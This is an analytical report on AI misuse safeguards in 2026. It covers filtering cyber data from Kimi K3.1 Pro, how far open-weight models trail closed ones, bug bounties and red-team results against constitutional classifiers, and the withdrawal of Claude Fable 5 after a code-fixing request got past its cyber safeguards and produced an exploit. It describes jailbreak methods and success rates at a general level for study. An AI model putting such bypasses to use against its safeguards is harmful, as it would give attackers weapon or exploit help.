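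While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the general data used in a middle stage of training contained some security material, and that the later reinforcement learning included some security tasks. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

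It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test required working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) reported the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
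|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor, and filtering removed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. An attacker who downloads the released model still gets a model far better at this work than K3.

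Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do in cyber, a more limited goal than making the model harmless, and by that standard the result looks better. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test without the removal, but it scored slightly lower, so the release gave attackers little help beyond what they could already download. Moonshot also says the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison because it relies on Moonshot's internal test.

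The weakness of this principle is that every developer can follow it while the field advances. If each company stays just below the best available model, none makes a dramatic leap. But a company that ignores the rule raises the limit for the others.

Filtering training data is especially hard in cyber because the dangerous skill builds on ordinary programming. A model that can analyse how a large program manages memory already has much of the ability needed to attack one. Moonshot could remove material on exploitation, but not the coding ability that made the model worth releasing. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate, because more of it depends on specialised knowledge that a model is unlikely to derive from general training data. But filtering would also withhold that knowledge from vaccine laboratories, and the developer would have to train a second model to restore it for approved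 users, rather than change a setting.

Someone with the weights could also undo filtering, though this takes more work than undoing refusal training. They could train the model further on the missing material, or include the relevant documents with the request. Filtering therefore hinders novices most, because they may not know which documents to look for.

### How far behind open-weight models are

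The case for hosted safeguards depends heavily on how soon open-weight models can do what hosted models do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this lag using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached it.

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models.

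Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and this is the better measure of how long hosted safeguards kept people from getting Fable 5.1's general level of ability without restrictions. The 93 days measure how far behind an attacker with the best open-weight model was in early December.

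AISI made separate estimates for cyber. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this second comparison because it used only a few networks, and none had active defenders.

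In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to compare GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
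|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 when the weights came out) |
| Raschka, overall, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 when the weights came out) |
| AISI, cyber, models released January to September 2025 | Leading models of the period | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

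AISI compared release dates, while Barry counted back from October, so the last two rows don't show that the gap widened between July and October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month or more by October, so its lag at release was shorter and falls within AISI's range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall ability for early 2026, which is close to Raschka's result.

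Open-weight models may lag further behind in cyber partly because some of them learn by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder raised this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber. If that is right, safeguards on hosted models may also delay open-weight ones, because refusals contain no exploits to learn from. Nobody has measured this effect, and K3.1 Pro's jump from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's test suggests that it wouldn't last long.

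### Are a few months worth having?

Critics can argue that hosted safeguards frustrate honest users while delaying attackers only briefly. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April, and about five months later anyone could download a model with nearly the same cyber score. Price doesn't hold attackers back either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

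AISI responds that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders who have the strongest closed models can look for flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, so the time can be useful. Defenders should also stay ahead as models improve. When an open-weight model matches April's closed models in September, defenders should have September's closed models, provided that developers have given them access.

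But after a flaw is found, the developer still has to write a fix and users have to install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) studied the time between the Firefox browser's makers publishing a fix and users receiving it, when an attacker can learn about the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits this way for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their early access to publish thousands of fixes therefore also give attackers hints about the flaws, and users who update slowly are exposed for longest.

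Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities as open weights, replied in The Next Web's article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. They can both be right, because most hospitals lack the skilled engineers that Hugging Face has to put a new model to work during an emergency.

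Autumn 2026 gave a first indication of what happens when the delay runs out. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and had caused little visible harm in its first month. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still expected faster growth in incidents and expensive repairs, not the collapse of public infrastructure, partly because an exploit is only one step in a successful attack.

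October is weak evidence for either side. Defenders may have found many of the disclosed flaws themselves with the help of closed models, and reporting and repairing a flaw is a success. No one can know how October would have gone if attackers had had Mythos since April and the software makers had started work on the same day. Still, the disclosures show how much repair remained after several months of privileged access, which makes it hard to believe that those months were worthless.

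The delay probably helps large software companies most, since they can get early access, repair their own code and send updates automatically. It also helps less as open-weight models close the gap. If those models were only two months behind in cyber capabilities, many organisations would barely have tested the first updates before attackers caught up.

Preparation is slower in biology, where no defence can be deployed as quickly as a software update. A government can't develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in the 64 days between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It might improve the screening of DNA orders in that time, but only if it had already prepared the rules and the technology. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. If it is around three months, hosted safeguards can delay a novice's access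 to dangerous help, but making that help harmless would take much longer.

The lag also gives developers a reason to relax old restrictions. Once an open-weight model matches a hosted one at finding software flaws, blocking that work on the hosted model does little to stop attackers but still inconveniences programmers. Developers could review each restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears, and keep the strictest rules for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

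## How well do the safeguards hold against attack?

Skilled attackers can still get past the best safeguards, but they often need hours or days where they once needed minutes. In December 2025 the UK government reported that every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. How much effort a bypass takes and how much harm follows matter more for the risk than whether one is possible. Red teams can measure the effort fairly well, but they mostly can't measure the harm.

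### The first classifiers under attack

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to test the prototype of Anthropic's first classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for one method that made the model answer all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people participated actively, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 requests and having at least three blocked. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

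Nobody won the full prize. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required similar detail, nobody got more than six answered.

The researchers set the standard this high because they were worried about novices, who can't check a model's science and need specific instructions for most steps of a long process.

The prototype was also too strict for normal service, so its success was weak evidence about a system people could use. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. Anthropic bases its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one question, who together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

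The classifiers held for five days, then four participants passed all eight levels in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two methods didn't meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could investigate people who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against new attacks. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report what worked.

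### Did the newer classifiers do better?

Cunningham and colleagues tested Constitutional Classifiers++, the January 2026 successor, by counting the serious flaws red teamers found per attempt. A flaw was serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Language models graded the answers against a checklist of key information for each question. The researchers counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their messages refused, to exclude people using the programme for something else.

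| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design (separate input and output classifiers) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system (probe, then probe and classifier together) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final system's rate is less than a third of the old design's, but one flaw is very little to go on. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average (13 × 198/695). If flaws turn up independently of each other, the Poisson formula for rare events gives the chance of finding one or none:

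P(0 or 1) = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

The gain is plausible but uncertain, because a system no better than the old design would still do this well about 12% of the time. That figure rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which was estimated from 13 flaws.

Pooling the three newer systems gives a somewhat clearer result. Together they had eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally hard to break, we would expect the newer three to have about 12 of the 21 flaws, and they would have eight or fewer a little under 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the move to exchange classifiers helped. There is hardly any evidence that the final system is harder to break than the other two. At the combined rate of those two, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 flaws on average, and one or none about half the time. The final system's clear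 advantage is that it costs much less to run.

The tests differed in more than the classifiers, which these calculations don't account for. Before testing the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the grading checklists. It also raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. The practice material should have made flaws easier to find, while the lower pay for partial success might have discouraged people from reporting an attack that answered six questions. A single talented participant can also find several flaws, so the discoveries may not be independent.

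The hours participants reported don't show a steady improvement either. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and took 27 hours on average. One attack on the single-exchange classifier did the same, and took 100 hours. Serious flaws in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average, and the only one in the final system took 30.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty with no winner therefore shows only that the entrants failed with the tools and time they had.

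### Fable 5 before its launch

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that outside red teamers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The red-teaming organisations it hired had not found one for long cyber tasks either, although AISI had made progress towards one during brief testing.

The bounty result is only weak evidence that Fable 5's classifiers are better than those of 2025. The public challenge of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would find none about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the subjects and participants were different, but a bounty of that size would probably have found none even if the classifiers had not improved. AISI's partial success is more informative because it took so little time.

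Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed against the live system.

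A separate automated campaign got some harmful answers from every Claude model it attacked. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a list of 7,826 harmful aims and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The most effective kind of attack succeeded on 5.0% of aims against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

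The study used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1 and ran one campaign against Fable 5 at only partial scale, so the higher figure for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that its safeguards got worse. The attacks sought many kinds of harmful answers, so the rates don't measure the biology and cyber classifiers alone. They do show that an automated attacker can get some harmful answers from well-defended models without a human expert guiding it, though a 5% success rate falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

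### How long experts need

AISI often measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to break it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave the times behind this difference in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He said that the time to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

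Protection also varied within models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently put most of their work into the area that worried them most. AISI reports that joint biology tests with OpenAI and Anthropic still found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

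Davies also compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with how well they resisted jailbreaks. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. If that still holds, developers can't expect models to become harder to jailbreak just because they become more capable, and have to work on resistance separately.

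The published times from 2026 don't show another large jump. In the spring, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

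GPT-5.6 went through more testing. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the system card as reported by the security company Penligent. Jailbreaking did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive security skills. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

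Safeguards may have improved even though the times are similar. AISI's red team also gets better with practice and has better tools, so it may find more in six hours in 2026 than it did in seven in 2025. Tight restrictions are also harder to apply in cyber, which the 2026 results concern, because of the legitimate work there. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, based on offline tests and internal and external red teaming.

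Outsiders can follow this trend only if developers keep giving testers access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic has since given evaluators including METR and SecureBio access similar to an employee's. That should let them see more than a tester who can only send requests, but evaluators invited by a company cannot replace a government body that can compare several companies' models by the same method.

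### Cheap attacks on four companies' models

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared how well four companies' models resisted the same attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers assembled the attacks mostly from publicly known techniques, 1,000 of them at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

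| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and 46% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal. The experts had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and found none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did as badly or worse in the other four areas.

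The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, also says that the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's particular tools, and that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify a model as secure.

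Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, although AISI had found one in every round of testing before launch. The results are compatible because OpenAI had taken measures against the attacks AISI reported, and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. A model can withstand every technique in a collection of known attacks and still fail when an expert spends a day attacking it.

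FAR.AI's test is therefore most informative about attackers with little skill, and how well safeguards stop them varies greatly between companies. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did even worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

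Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has newer results for models from late 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small rates like these add up if an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts. At 5.7%, it would take about 12. Real attempts aren't independent, since a weak method may fail every time. Account-level monitoring should also be able to detect 50 attempts to get help with a chemical weapon.

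In Gray Swan's newest public competition, held in the second half of November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model.

A model can also resist jailbreaks well and still answer too many dangerous questions when users ask them directly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Some of this gap may arise because OpenAI and SecureBio draw the line between safe and high-risk prompts differently.

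Tests that measure only refusals have the opposite weakness, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques.

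### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, because the model has to deal with the jailbreak as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a science test fell from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The lower score is not much better than guessing, which would get about 25% on this four-option multiple-choice test, so an attacker who relied on the model's answers would often be wrong.

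After the other attack, the model was right about half the time on questions that are hard even for specialists. That could still help someone who can check the answers. It could also help someone who asks the same question several times and compares the results, unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

Stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model roughly a generation older, did without a jailbreak.

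Published research also shows that a well-resourced attacker can get past deployed classifiers most of the time with almost no loss in the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that developers' arguments that a model is safe to release no longer rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

Jailbreaks may still make models worse at harder work, which would offer some protection. Across all the models, the performance loss averaged 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on the one that relied most on recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 on a many-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. Small errors can accumulate over a long task. That might slow down an attacker who wants the model to plan a whole project, but it does little against one who only needs a few facts. AISI's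 findings on GPT-5.6 suggest that the best cyber jailbreaks don't reduce performance at all.

### From a jailbreak to harm

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by severity, as security teams already do with software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale based on how much extra capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of requests it works on, and how easy it is to use.

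Most of the figures above measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which can be much greater than the effort needed to use one. A red teamer may need 30 hours to find a method, but if they post it online, others may be able to copy it in minutes until the developer notices and blocks it. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window is therefore more dangerous than an equally powerful one that only its inventor can use.

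The same cost deters some attackers more than others. Having to spend $14,000 would put off most lone amateurs, but a ransomware gang could recover that from one victim, and a government could easily afford it.

OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and says it places barriers along the whole chain so that an attacker who completes one step should fail at another. This argument is good for narrow jailbreaks but weaker for universal ones, which could get the attacker past the same classifier at each step. Account monitoring might still catch the attacker, and in biology the difficulty of the laboratory work might still stop them.

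The tests can't show how often these later barriers would hold. Graders compare a jailbroken answer with an unguarded model's answer, which might itself be wrong. Nobody follows the instructions to see whether they work. Bounty participants also have permission to attack, so they can make thousands of attempts that might get an ordinary account banned. A real attacker would have to find a jailbreak more discreetly or keep opening new accounts.

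Nearly all the cases of actual misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved its older or smaller models, so these records don't fill the gap in the evidence. They do suggest that many criminals get what they want from models with weaker protection.

### Anthropic pauses general releases

Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of the two best-defended models in FAR.AI's comparison. Four months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models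 require".

The pause applies to general release, and Amodei tied its end to better classifiers rather than a date. Anthropic had also kept its own staff from making full use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei was referring to models more capable than those already on sale, and he didn't say that the classifiers on existing models had failed. But a classifier that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, even if it stops the same share of attacks, because each attack that gets through can do more damage.

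## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show?

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users to comply with a US government order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and they had no agreed way to measure it. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

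### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

The Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The order came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

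Officials first tried to get Anthropic to act voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #173* that officials called Amodei and later complained that he hadn't taken the problem seriously enough. Amodei had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone and left its older models running.

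On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after nearly three weeks offline. Mythos 5's remaining partners, including those abroad, had to wait while Anthropic arranged their access with the government.

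### The government's account

In a brief public explanation, the administration cited national security and said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. It attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

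None of these statements explains what an attacker could do with the jailbroken model but not with another model. Anthropic said the directive letter contained no specific details of the concern either, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The government and Anthropic may not have had the same evidence in mind. CNAS wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one jailbreak.

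CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, later tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had acted against a model whose safeguards its own specialists later rated highly. The two judgments can be consistent, since even very good safeguards might not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model.

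Outsiders have had little chance to check. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### How serious was the bypass?

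Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had unlocked nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't give them more. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so the same prompt might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but one report can't establish the most the technique could achieve.

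Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On 12 June it said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it added that the model had written an exploit. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, the classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so a safeguard had partly failed, even though the exploit code was unremarkable.

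Anthropic also argued against the government's standard, saying that withdrawing models because of narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases, since every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. There was also a precedent in GPT-5.5, which was publicly available in June even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in the spring. OpenAI updated its safeguards after that finding.

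But the proof shows only that a bypass always exists, not how hard it is to find or how much harm it allows. A government could reasonably tolerate a jailbreak on one model but not on a much more dangerous one, and such a rule would stop only a few releases.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter makes the case for treating Fable 5 more strictly. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too great a cyber risk for public release, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 could carry much of the risk that kept Mythos 5 private. The newsletter argues that a foreseeable risk of that size from any other technology could prompt a government to intervene.

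This argument is sound if a bypass gives access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. No one has shown that Amazon's technique did. A finding by AISI supports the argument better. According to CNAS, Anthropic's launch documents for Fable 5 disclosed that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it within days to longer, agentic tasks. That was more worrying than a request to fix some code, and it was public before the government acted.

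Anthropic responds that it never relied on the classifiers alone, because it also used monitoring to catch the jailbreaks that worked. It believed this made the risk from Fable 5 comparable to that of models already on the market. The model was public for only three days before the withdrawal, too short a time to test that belief.

### Can a classifier separate attack from defence?

Mowshowitz thought the government was asking for something impossible. Officials said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But a model can't repair a security flaw without finding it, and anyone who sees the repair can work out what the flaw was and attack systems that still have it. Fable 5 might refuse an open request to hack a server and still give an attacker what they needed by fixing the server's code. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had to either stop trying to block such requests or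 take away much of the model's ability to code.

Anthropic published its own attempt at a dividing line in July, when it set out four categories of cyber work.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
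| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Some prohibited work also has defensive uses. Security teams practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with it because real attackers do this so often and it can cause so much harm.

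Finding vulnerabilities appears in two rows, which differ in how hard the flaw is to find. Difficulty makes sense as a measure of uplift, but it is an awkward rule for a classifier. The request "Fix this program" is the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could spot, and nobody may know which until the model has found it. The boundary between the rows also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

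### The repair and its price

Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier would block a new one.

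Mowshowitz was therefore wrong that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but the extra false positives in ordinary coding suggest he was right about the kind of downside blocking it would have. Anthropic later moved towards the first of his two options by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities.

The repair did little to stop people from finding the particular flaws described in the report. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so the user may get much the same answer. The block does prevent people from using the technique to get anything from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 couldn't produce. That helps only if the technique could have worked on harder problems, and Anthropic had argued that the reported bypass didn't show that it could.

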